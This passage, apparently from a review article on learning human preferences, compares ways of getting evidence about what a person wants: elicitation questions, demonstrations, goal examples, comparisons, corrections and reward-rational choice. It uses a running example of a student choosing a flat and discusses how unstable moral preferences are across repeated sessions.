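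Participants reported that answering the model's questions was no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. There was also little sign that the questions changed their minds. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had talked to the model or written a paragraph on their own. The questions could still have swayed individuals in opposite directions, but they probably didn't sway people strongly in one direction.

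### Reflecting on a value

Some preferences are vague even to the person who holds them, so a direct question may not get far. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) for values like respect. It combines questions with examples for the person to criticise:

1. The system sorts recordings of an agent's behaviour into groups and shows the person the most typical one from each, so that she sees a varied selection.
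2. She says whether each one shows respect, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others that she could consider. She responds to both. If this changes her view, she goes through the examples again.
4. From a second set, the system picks the recording it is least certain about and asks for her verdict and her reason. It repeats this until its uncertainty falls below a threshold.
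5. The language model then judges new behaviour on her behalf, with the whole conversation in front of it.

The uncertainty in step 4 is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts. If the system assigns a probability of 0.8 to o6 suiting the student, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. If both probabilities are 0.5, the uncertainty is 1. The studies allowed only one pass through each loop to save time, so they don't show how well the stopping rule works.

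In the first study, 21 students defined respectful behaviour for an agent picking apples on a small grid divided into orchards. In the second, nine students decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Each participant then labelled 50 cases, some of which were used to test the predictions. Blair and colleagues compared IRDA with a version that used examples and explanations but left out the reflection in step 3. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 of each person's labels.

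| Share of verdicts predicted correctly | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| The same without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respect are adjusted for the unequal numbers of the two verdicts.)

Reflection helped in both studies, though the second had nine participants and its result was borderline (p = 0.05). A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance on respect, because people meant such different things by the word. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the grid, while three others used seven features each.

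The networks did much better on driving, where people agreed more. They needed 30 labels, compared with six examples for IRDA, but at the pace participants labelled the driving cases, giving 30 labels would take about 7 minutes. The conversation took more than 18 minutes on average. Participants may have labelled faster because they had already practised. These results suggest that the conversation was a poor use of someone's time for driving, though it was the better option for respect.

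IRDA also changed some of the opinions it was measuring. Five of the 21 participants in the first study revised their idea of respect after seeing alternatives the system suggested. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. But participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so part of IRDA's advantage could come from predicting views it had helped create.

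### How well newer models ask

GATE and IRDA told a model to ask questions and gave it a procedure to follow. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do when they also have to decide when to stop asking. It used ten sets of problems, ranging from competition mathematics to everyday social situations.

All the users were simulated. Each had a few hidden preferences about how the model should explain its answer, for instance with little jargon or with some reassurance. At every turn, the model could ask about a preference or give its answer, up to a limit of five turns. The score compares its final answer with a generic one, which it wrote without knowing anything about the user, and with one it wrote after seeing all her preferences:

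score = 100 × (after asking − generic) ÷ (fully informed − generic)

A score of 100 means that asking was as good as knowing everything, and a negative score means that asking made the answer fit the user worse than the generic one did. Of the 210 combinations of a model and a problem set, 61 (29.0%) had negative scores. Each score covers many conversations, so this is not the share of individual answers that got worse. Scores ranged from −50.4 to 40.3, so even the best combination closed only about two fifths of the gap between the generic answer and one based on knowing everything.

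Asking too little seems to be part of the explanation. The models asked about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to get better results. But when the researchers made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more helped only on social problems and worsened results on mathematics and science.

The models' accuracy also fell, from 65.2% with no personalisation to 60.1% after asking. Most of that drop occurred even when they received the preferences at the start (61.8%), so the main difficulty was satisfying the preferences while solving the problem. This difficulty matters less in a flat search, where ordinary code can do the ranking.

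The simulated users answered each question factually and volunteered nothing else. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it removes one of the main ways real people help. For example, a student asked about her budget might well add that she is bringing her own bed.

Saracay and colleagues found the opposite pattern in somewhat newer models, also with simulated users. The models, which included GPT-5.2, typically asked six to ten questions per conversation. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the shopper had already said clearly. When one shopper asked for a mystery film with a strong female lead, GPT-5.2 asked over several turns how strict each requirement was.

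Questions also couldn't draw out preferences that shoppers formed only after getting examples or explanations. GPT-5.2 found the right item 57% of the time when questions could draw out every preference, but 27.7% of the time when some preferences required an example or explanation.

Models can also ask about the wrong thing. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), several models had to ask questions to work out the hidden goals of a person, played by another model. Most of the questions were about the goals of the robot that was meant to help. Fewer than 20% of the questions from one model, Qwen, were purely about clarifying goals.

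### People with no history

Asking matters most when the system has never met the user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask what to do about a headache. A marathon runner with a race tomorrow wants ibuprofen because it works fast. A pregnant woman should avoid it, but she doesn't know this, so she has no reason to mention her pregnancy.

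A single request can involve 20 to 30 possible preferences, of which each user cares about only two to four. Their method, Pep, exploits the fact that preferences go together. It first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to occur in the same person. For a new user, it then repeats three steps:

1. It asks about the preference whose answer is expected to give the most information about the whole profile.
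2. It uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what kind of person she is.
3. It revises its predictions for every other preference, including those it will never ask about.

In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Pep first asks both how much they like a conversational tone, then asks the one who likes it about humour and the one who doesn't about formal definitions. A language model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions.

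Bose and colleagues tested Pep on four of the PrefDisco problem sets, again with simulated users and a limit of five questions. The scores use the same scale, on which 100 means an answer did as well as one written with full knowledge of the user.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model instructed to ask | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
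| A language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| No questions, assuming average preferences | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Pep | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Pep came first on all four sets, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers compared with 8 billion in the trained language model. Assuming that everyone has average preferences came close without asking any questions, and beat the trained language model on three of the four sets. Pep's five questions raised the score only 4 to 6 points above that. Pep needed about one fewer question when they were chosen carefully instead of at random. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what other people want, which carries the risk described earlier for anyone with unusual preferences.

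The pregnant user has such an unusual need, and Pep might not find it. If 3% of the people who ask about headaches are pregnant, the answer to "Are you pregnant?" provides at most 0.19 bits of information, while a question about tone that divides users evenly can provide one bit. A system that maximises information would probably ask about tone.

It would choose a different question if it accounted for the consequences. If the penalty is 1 point for the wrong tone and 1,000 for recommending ibuprofen to a pregnant woman, asking about tone saves half a point on average and asking about pregnancy saves 30. Bose and colleagues didn't test a case like this. Their experiments were about how to explain an answer, they removed very rare preferences from the data, and they say Pep doesn't help people form preferences they have not yet considered.

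The example does suggest, though, that it is better to ask about people's circumstances than their preferences. Asking the woman whether she cares about the safety of her medicine would reveal very little, but she can easily say whether she is pregnant. Likewise, a student who has never thought about the thickness of walls can still answer "Do you play an instrument?" Such questions help even if the person doesn't know why the answer matters, provided the system has that information.

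### Is it worth the burden?

People disagree about how much a system should ask because questions take time and can also suggest answers. IRDA's alternatives changed what some people meant by "respect", and the question about housing type led the student to ask for an apartment she didn't need.

Asking people questions can also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as renting a flat in Chicago or buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, someone who had said she would install the lock herself was recommended one she could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive and she needed it within one.

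| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it concerned something else (43%).

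This doesn't necessarily mean the questions made them less careful. The assistant tailored its recommendations to their answers, whereas the other group got one of two options at random for each preference. Some people may therefore have accepted a faulty recommendation because it suited them better in other respects. But the group that answered questions did spend a third less time reading, and they weren't significantly better or worse at noticing the mistakes.

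These costs are a better reason to avoid long questionnaires than to avoid asking at all. A system that never asks will recommend ibuprofen to the pregnant woman who doesn't mention her pregnancy. Asking is most worthwhile when the person can answer in a few words and the answer could change the recommendation. It is less worthwhile when people would have to make up a preference on the spot, and showing them some options first may then work better, as it did with FlatFinder.

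Whatever the system asks, it should check its recommendation against the requirements she has already stated. If she said "nothing over 700 francs" and then answered two questions about her walk to the university, she may not notice that the recommended flat costs 800.

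## How do these methods compare with learning from demonstrations, goal examples and feedback?

Most research on value learning relies on demonstrations, examples of the finished result, or a person's reactions to what the system has done, rather than on remarks or questions. Some of this evidence takes the person no extra effort to provide. For example, a student who lets a system watch her search for a flat doesn't have to answer any questions. But her behaviour can leave questions about what she wants that a single remark would answer.

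### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts more or less well by her own standards, and searches for a reward function under which her behaviour makes sense. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use a Bayesian version for robots:

1. Describe each possible movement by a few features, such as its distance from an obstacle, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them.
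2. Start with every set of weights equally probable.
3. Assume that the person tends to demonstrate movements with a high reward, though not always the best one.
4. Use Bayes' rule to find the weights that make her demonstrations probable.

A student who rents a flat from a known list gives a one-step demonstration. If she takes the cheapest flat that meets her need, renting o4 provides the same evidence as naming it her favourite. It gives H1 (unfurnished), H2 (near) and H3 (near and unfurnished) probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A record of her whole search could provide more evidence. If she visited o3, turned it down and kept looking until she found o4, H1 would be hard to believe, because o3 is also unfurnished and no more expensive.

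A demonstration is limited by the person's skill. Palan and colleagues point out that people find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints, so the system may learn from clumsy, unintended movements. People may also want a system to behave differently from them. Palan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people didn't want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they do. Similarly, a student who always takes the first flat she visits might want an assistant to search a bit longer.

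### Examples of the finished result

A goal example leaves out the steps. To teach a robot to open a door, someone supplies pictures of open doors. She can do this for tasks she couldn't carry out herself, or for tasks she does with two arms when the robot has only one. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, train robots from such examples without learning a reward function first:

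1. The person supplies examples of success, and a classifier learns to give them high scores.
2. The robot acts, and stores each situation together with the one that followed it.
3. The classifier learns to score each stored situation partly by its own prediction for the next one. If the next situation looks likely to lead to success, so does this one.
4. The robot shifts towards actions with higher scores, then goes back to step 2.

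The third step carries the idea of success backwards, from the open door to the hand on the handle.

Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on seven simulated tasks, with 200 examples of success for each. Their method beat earlier ones on all seven, and learned tasks such as hammering in a nail, on which the others made no progress. In another test, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed every time. The robot couldn't reproduce any example exactly, but it still learned the task. The method failed when the researchers gave it complete demonstrations instead of end results, presumably because most moments in a demonstration are not yet successes.

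Goal examples have a gap that more examples can't fill. The chance that a given state counts as a success is

(share of the success examples in that state ÷ share of all the person's visits to that state) × her overall success rate

and the examples reveal only the first of these shares. For instance, a housing service might know that 80% of the students who were happy with their flats lived within 10 minutes of the university. If half of all students live that near, a near flat is four times as likely as a distant one to make its tenant happy. If 80% of them do, distance makes no difference.

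Any method that learns from success examples has to assume something about where the person spends her time, usually that she spends it in the same states as the robot. Eysenbach and colleagues describe how this can go wrong when a person tidies up by putting things on shelves at eye level. The robot mostly works near the floor, so it infers that higher shelves are better. They also derive a cautious version that prepares for the worst case, which leads the robot to try to reach many of the examples, not just the easiest ones. The size principle has the same problem when a system doesn't know how a person came across her example.

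### Comparisons and corrections

Feedback comes after the system has proposed something. With comparisons, the system shows two options, the person picks one, and the system updates its estimate of the weights using the Bradley–Terry model and Bayes' rule. Palan and colleagues choose each new pair so that even the less informative answer should rule out as many weights as possible.

With a correction, the person changes the proposal herself. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe how a robot can learn from a push:

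1. The robot starts on a movement, and the person pushes its arm.
2. The system works out the complete movement that the push implies. It bends the original path smoothly through the new point and keeps the start and end where they were.
3. It assumes that this movement suits her better than the ones she would have got by pushing in other ways, and updates the weights.

A simpler method treats the correction as a comparison between the new movement and the original one. The difference between these readings can be large. Suppose that o4 has gone, the system proposes o1, and the student replaces it with o6. Using the scores with rent included and β at 1, the two readings give:

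| What the system takes the correction to mean | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers o6 to o1 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| She prefers o6 to all the other flats that are left | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Under H3 she would have picked o7, so the second reading almost rules out H3. That conclusion is right if she looked through the whole list. If she noticed o6 only because it was next to o1 on the screen, her choice doesn't show that H3 is false, yet the system is nearly certain that it is.

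### Everything as a choice

Jeon and colleagues built a general account around this problem. They treat whatever a person does or says as a choice from a set of alternatives, even when nobody has shown her the set. They call this reward-rational choice, and its formula is

P(choice) = e^(β × R(choice)) ÷ (sum of e^(β × R) over all the alternatives)

As before, β measures how closely she follows her reward function R. A reward function can score flats and movements but not sentences or pushes, so the system first has to decide what each choice stands for. If a choice could stand for several things, R(choice) is their average score.

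| What the person does | The alternatives | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two options | The two options | The option she picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything she could have done | What she did |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every other push | The movement that results |
| Switches a robot off | Leaving it on | The robot staying where it is |
| Gives an instruction | Everything else she could have said | Any course of action that fits her words |
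| Leaves a room in a certain state | Every other state of the room | Anything she could have done that ends in that state |

The last row covers evidence people give without knowing it. If a carpet between a robot and its goal has no marks on it, people have probably been walking around it on purpose.

For instructions, the formula amounts to the rational speech act model. It deals fairly well with the question that led the housing tool to a wrong conclusion, whether the student wants a room, a studio or an apartment. If each answer is given the average score of the flats that fit it, apartments score −1.8 under H1, studios −4 and rooms −4.5, so she answers "apartment" 84% of the time. She does so 2% of the time under H2 and 24% under H3. After the answer "apartment", the system gives H1 a probability of 0.76, H2 0.02 and H3 0.21. It correctly treats the answer as evidence that she needs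 an unfurnished flat, and o4 still has the highest expected score. The calculation assumes that she knows roughly which flats are unfurnished, and it requires "unfurnished" to be among the hypotheses.

Jeon and colleagues add that a person who can give several kinds of feedback also chooses which kind to give. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, so she probably thought a correction wouldn't be enough. By the same reasoning, if a student types a sentence about her bed when she could have clicked on another flat, her effort is some evidence that the bed matters.

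### A good question matters more than the kind of evidence

Using one formula for all kinds of evidence lets us compare them on the same scale. As before, the student's preference for o4 over o1 changes almost nothing. We then ask her to choose between o6 and o3, ignoring rent. If she gives the right answer 90% of the time under H1 and H2, and guesses under H3 because neither flat meets both needs, then choosing o6 gives H1, H2 and H3 probabilities of 0.07, 0.60 and 0.33.

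The table shows how much information each kind of evidence should provide, on average, before anyone knows what she will do. The system starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. In the demonstrations, she always takes the cheapest flat that meets her need.

| Evidence | Expected information |
|---|---|
| She compares o4 with o1 | 0 bits |
| She compares o6 with o3 | 0.35 bits |
| She rents from the full list | 0.32 bits |
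| She rents after o3 has gone | 0 bits |
| She rents after o4 has gone | 1.58 bits |

One comparison is useless, and the other is about as informative as watching her rent from the full list. Demonstrations vary even more in how informative they are. If o3 has gone, she takes o4 under all three hypotheses, so the system learns nothing from her choice. If o4 has gone, she takes o3 under H1, o6 under H2 and o7 under H3, so one choice is enough to identify the right hypothesis. A choice is informative when the three kinds of student would choose differently from the same alternatives. A system can select such alternatives when it picks a pair to ask about, but it has no control over which flats are on the market when she rents one.

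A demonstration can provide more information than a comparison. The answer to a comparison provides at most one bit, while a choice among seven flats can provide up to 2.8 bits if there are enough hypotheses to tell apart. A robot arm can move in far more than seven ways, which helps to explain why demonstrations work so well in robotics.

The formula also shows how to combine evidence. If each piece depends only on what the person wants, the system multiplies their probabilities. When a student rents o4 and later prefers o6 to o3, the system assigns 0.03 to H1, 0.62 to H2 and 0.34 to H3. Each kind of evidence can have its own β, so a clumsy demonstration counts for less than a careful answer. *MAVRL* (2026) similarly trains a single reward model on several kinds of feedback, without anyone having to balance them by hand.

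Other systems use each kind of evidence for a different purpose. Bobu and colleagues, for example, learned features from similarity judgements and weights from comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that sources of reward information can conflict. For example, a student may say she has to be near the university and then rent o3. Multiplying the probabilities resolves such conflicts in favour of whichever source has the higher β, so a badly chosen β can make the system disregard the source that was right.

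### What behaviour can't settle

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The student who rents o4 illustrates three versions of this problem, only one of which does much harm.

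- Adding 10 points to the score of every flat changes none of her choices. This is harmless, since it changes none of the system's recommendations either.
- A reward function that gives every flat the same score also fits, because whatever she rents is then as good as anything else. Bayes' rule gives this explanation little credit, since it makes o4 no more likely than the other six flats.
- H2 and H3 both lead her to o4, but they disagree about what to offer once o4 has gone. However often she rents o4 from the same list, the two stay equally probable.

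Comparisons help with the third version because they can include flats she would never rent. Later methods of inverse reinforcement learning add a criterion for choosing among the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, such as how probable each function makes them. This criterion selects a reward function, but it can't replace the missing evidence about decisions the person never had to make.

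A deeper problem is that behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. In the formula for reward-rational choice, β and R appear only as a product, so doubling every score and halving β gives exactly the same probabilities. So does reversing the sign of both, which describes a student who hates o4 and reliably picks what she hates. That description is absurd, but no choice she makes could rule it out, so the system has to assume from the start that people tend to choose what they want.

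More ordinary cases are harder to dismiss, such as a student who rents o1 every year. She may care only about rent, or she may be an H3 student who sorts the adverts by price and never looks past the second one. Both explanations predict o1 with certainty. Shuffling the adverts would distinguish them, but only if the system includes the second explanation among its hypotheses and can control the order of the list.

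### Does talking get round the problem?

There is a good case that a student's remarks can add to what her choices show, because she can talk about flats she has never had to choose between and about her own mistakes. If she says "I wish I'd had room for my own bed", the system learns something that years of her renting o1 could not have shown. If the probability of this remark is 0.3 when she is the H3 student who doesn't scroll, and 0.05 when only rent matters to her, then hearing it raises the probability of H3 from 0.5 to 0.86.

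However, the 0.3 and the 0.05 are assumptions too. Some people grumble about whatever flat they have, and if she would make the remark with probability 0.3 either way, the odds stay even. The student who picks what she hates could also say the opposite of what she wants, since the formula for sentences contains the same β and R. A listener can treat a remark as evidence only if they already have a view about why people say things. Jeon and colleagues themselves caution that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

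Logically, the second case seems right. Volunteered context can't prove what someone wants any more than her choices can, but it is still worth having because choices and remarks tend to go wrong for different reasons. For example, a bad habit of sorting by price distorts what she rents but may not distort what she complains about, while an urge to sound sensible has more effect on the reasons she gives than on which lease she signs. A wrong explanation of what she wants has to fit both her choices and her remarks, which for most people should be harder than fitting one. Having both doesn't protect against error when the same mistaken belief shapes them, such as the belief that only apartments come unfurnished.

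### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Fairly few experiments directly test which kind of evidence works better, and most of them use simulated people. The best-supported combination is demonstrations followed by comparisons.

Palan and colleagues use demonstrations to get a rough idea of the weights and then refine it with comparisons. They first tested this on simulated people in three settings: a car on a motorway, a spacecraft landing, and a robot arm reaching for a goal. One demonstration and 10 comparisons got the system as close to the true weights as 30 comparisons alone for the car, 35 for the spacecraft and 20 for the arm.

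More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, starting from three was worse than starting from one. Good demonstrations are harder to give for an arm, and several poor ones made the system more confident in the wrong weights. Asking people to rank the options also helped, and ranking three was as informative as choosing the best of five.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They used two methods, one with five demonstrations alone and the other with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had picked these numbers so that both methods worked about equally well for a simulated user. Participants thought the robot trained with the combination did the task better, and they preferred that method for future use (p = 0.02 for both). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often put too much weight on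 avoiding the block. When the block was closer to this robot than in training, the robot sometimes didn't reach for the goal at all.

The combination wasn't noticeably easier to use, though. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several people complained about the wait.

Other work supports the same order. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated system pick the most informative kind of feedback at each step, it chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) presents a theorem that this order is the most efficient. The explanation in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) is that demonstrations give a broad picture but are noisy and may miss aspects of what the person wants, while comparisons can isolate one doubtful point at a time.

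This advice may not apply to flats. A demonstration is a good start when the person chooses among thousands of movements, but the student chooses among only a few adverts, and renting a flat commits her for a year. Comparing o6 with o3 would be a better first step for her.

### Six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more kinds of evidence than anyone else here. They trained reward models for ten simulated environments, such as walking robots and motorway driving, on six kinds of feedback:

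- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups.

Each kind of feedback had 10,000 items. Comparisons are the standard choice in current practice, but other kinds matched or beat them in every part of the study. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations beat them in one environment, a swimming robot. Descriptions also held up better than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added errors to the feedback.

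This result only weakly supports learning from what people say, because a program produced all the feedback from the true reward function. Each "description" was a number, the average true reward of a group of situations. A student who says "anything on a main road is bad" gives something vaguely similar, but she couldn't do it 10,000 times or attach accurate numbers. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from real people would be difficult.

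Combining all six kinds had mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, and in one version gave less weight to the uncertain ones. The combination did as well as the best single kind for one running robot, but for a walking robot it was no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Simple averaging is cruder than multiplying probabilities, so these results are only a weak argument against combining evidence in general. Their early tests suggest that a few well-chosen kinds work better together than all six.

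### Adding words to comparisons

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) tested more directly what language adds. The system starts from an instruction such as "I prefer routes that are safe and scenic". A language model turns it into several guesses at the weights, and weights close to those guesses get a higher probability. The person's answers to comparison questions then update the probabilities as usual, and any explanations she gives for her answers go back to the language model.

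In one test, a simulated household robot had to avoid things like bumping into furniture or putting plates on the floor. The simulated person named the concern that had most influenced each choice. This table gives the results after five answers, with five language models.

| Evidence | Choices predicted correctly | Extra cost of the robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 82% | 1.40 |
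| With language, Mistral 7B | 92% | 0.67 |
| With language, GPT-4o | 87% | 0.89 |
| With language, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 1.00 |
| With language, Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 0.55 |
| With language, GPT-4o mini | 83% | 3.90 |

Four of the five language models reduced the gap between how well the robot behaved and how well it would have behaved with the true weights. GPT-4o mini nearly tripled that gap because it badly misread some of the instructions, although its accuracy on comparisons looked normal. These are old models, and current ones presumably misread fewer instructions. Even so, a misread instruction can make the robot behave worse than it would with no instruction.

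In a second test, on planning car routes, language helped most when there were few comparisons, and its advantage shrank as more were added. Language seemed to show almost immediately which concerns mattered more than others. Comparisons mostly adjusted the overall size of the weights, which in the Bradley–Terry model determines how consistently a person chooses. It would make sense for a housing assistant, too, to use a remark or two to find out what matters and comparisons to check the trade-offs.

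Mahmud and colleagues also had a language model screen the questions, using the simulated person's comments about which earlier questions were too hard. In the route test, this raised the share of questions the simulated person could answer from 43% to 58%. None of these tests involved real people, so they did not include cases where someone made up a reason or forgot to mention what mattered.

### Asking about what a demonstration missed

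People can't pay attention to everything when they demonstrate a task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen. She keeps it well away from the stove but not consistently away from other people. A system that takes her demonstrations at face value will conclude that she doesn't much mind where the knife goes near people. Their method tries to correct this:

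1. The system uses the variation in her demonstrations to work out which features she attended to and which she neglected. A language model picks out features that have nothing to do with the task.
2. The system keeps what it learned about the features she attended to, throws away what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.
3. It then asks the comparisons that should provide the most information. These now mostly concern the neglected features.
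4. It can also name the neglected feature and ask her to focus on it when she answers.

In simulations, the standard method also started with demonstrations and then used comparisons. The first three steps gave a reward 13% higher than the standard method after five comparisons, and 11% higher after ten. The largest gain was 31%, after four comparisons.

When the simulated person had neglected only one feature, naming it in the fourth step helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions went on. The example of the flats shows why. If the system asks the student to compare o6 with o7 on furniture alone, she will pick o7 if she needs an unfurnished flat. But because she was asked to ignore the rent, her answer doesn't show whether being unfurnished is worth another 100 francs a month.

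Twelve people then tried the method in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee. Correcting the demonstrations and naming the feature each led to a better reward function, and doing both worked best. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Participants still didn't clearly prefer naming the feature, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the others.

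The conditions favoured the method. The researchers had told participants the four things that mattered, the demonstrations came from a program, and the system had no uncertainty about which feature that program had neglected.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 other people who had guided a robot's arm by hand to give new demonstrations in an earlier study. Answering comparisons was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7). The difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not significant, and it almost disappeared when physical demand was excluded. So comparisons save people effort when the alternative is moving a heavy arm, but they would save very little for a student who only has to click on the flat she wants.

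Participants in this study could only click "Prefer A" or "Prefer B". They couldn't reply "keep it away from me, I burn easily", which might have been quicker than ten comparisons. Palan and colleagues' participants couldn't explain themselves either, and Mahmud and colleagues studied explanations without using real people. The closest thing to a test of explanations from real people is GATE's trial against written paragraphs and labelled examples, but it didn't include demonstrations. Whether volunteered remarks work better than demonstrations for real users is therefore still unknown, and probably depends on the task.

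### Costs and failures of each source

| Source | What it costs the person | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Doing the task herself, sometimes with awkward controls | Roughly what matters, over many features at once | She lacks the skill, neglects a feature, or wants the system to act differently from her |
| Goal example | Finding or arranging a finished result | What success looks like, even for tasks she can't do | The system mistakes what is common for what she prefers |
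| Comparison | Little effort for each pair, but often many pairs | How she trades off the features on which the pair differs | She would give the same answer whatever she wanted |
| Correction or critique | Noticing a fault and saying or showing what should change | What is wrong with this option, and sometimes a missing feature | The system misjudges which alternatives she considered |
| Example she gives | Naming one thing she likes | The kind of thing she has in mind | The system doesn't know how she picked it |
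| Similarity judgement | A hundred or more quick answers, which new users may be able to skip | Which features she notices | It doesn't show whether she likes or dislikes them |
| Stated reason | A sentence | Which feature decided a choice, and what to ignore | She offers a plausible reason that isn't the real one |
| Constraint or deadline | A sentence | Which options to drop, and which refusals aren't a matter of taste | The system applies it too strictly or for too long |
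| Answer to a question | Time, and perhaps some of her vigilance | Things she wouldn't have thought to mention | The question suggests the answer, or she has no view yet |

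## How can one tell whether the learned preferences are right?

Suppose a housing system has concluded that a student needs an unfurnished flat near the university. Nobody can directly observe what she wants, so any test of this conclusion has to compare it with something else she says or does. This is difficult because her answers can change with the wording of a question or from one week to the next.

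### Preferences worked out on the spot

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were identical. People can also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The order of questions in a survey also affects the preferences people express.

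The student might pick o6 over o3 when she sees them side by side, because a two-minute walk is appealing. If the system instead asks for the highest rent she would pay for each, she might think about her furniture and name a higher figure for o3. A system that asks only one kind of question could get consistent answers and miss this conflict.

Choosing can also change what a person wants. People often come to value an option more once they have picked it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. So if the system asks her to choose between two flats she likes almost equally, it may create the preference it is meant to measure.

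People don't make up all their preferences when asked. A student who owns a bed and a desk has a reason to want an unfurnished flat, however anybody phrases the question. She is more likely to be improvising when she says how many francs a walk that is five minutes shorter is worth to her.

### The same moral choice, repeated

Research on moral choices gives some idea of how large the problem is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order of presentation changed. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18% of the time.

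If someone departs from her usual answer at random 15% of the time, her two answers to the same question will contradict each other about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.26). A survey that asks each question only once can't reveal this inconsistency.

The groups in that research were small. In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed 404 people with at least three sessions each. Every session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. People who took longer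 to answer were also somewhat less consistent, which fits the idea that people answer slowly when the choice is close.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some disagreement is unavoidable because 60 answers can't determine eight weights exactly, but that alone wouldn't make the disagreement grow with time.

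People also changed in different ways. About half of them, the 196 whose answers were steadier on the repeated pairs, tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have become tired and taken shortcuts. A system should learn from the later answers if they had worked out what mattered, and from the earlier ones if they were tired. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. That would help, although people misreport their reasons too.

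### When well-chosen questions stop helping

Active learning, which means choosing each question for the information it should provide, relies on the earlier answers still being true. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they aren't in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons between options with 3 to 15 features. One active method chose the pair whose answer was most uncertain under its current model, a second, Bayesian one chose the pair with the highest expected information, and a third system chose pairs at random.

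The simulated people were hard to learn from because they changed their minds partway through, decided by rules that the system's weighted sum couldn't represent, or gave noisy answers. The table compares the Bayesian method with asking random questions.

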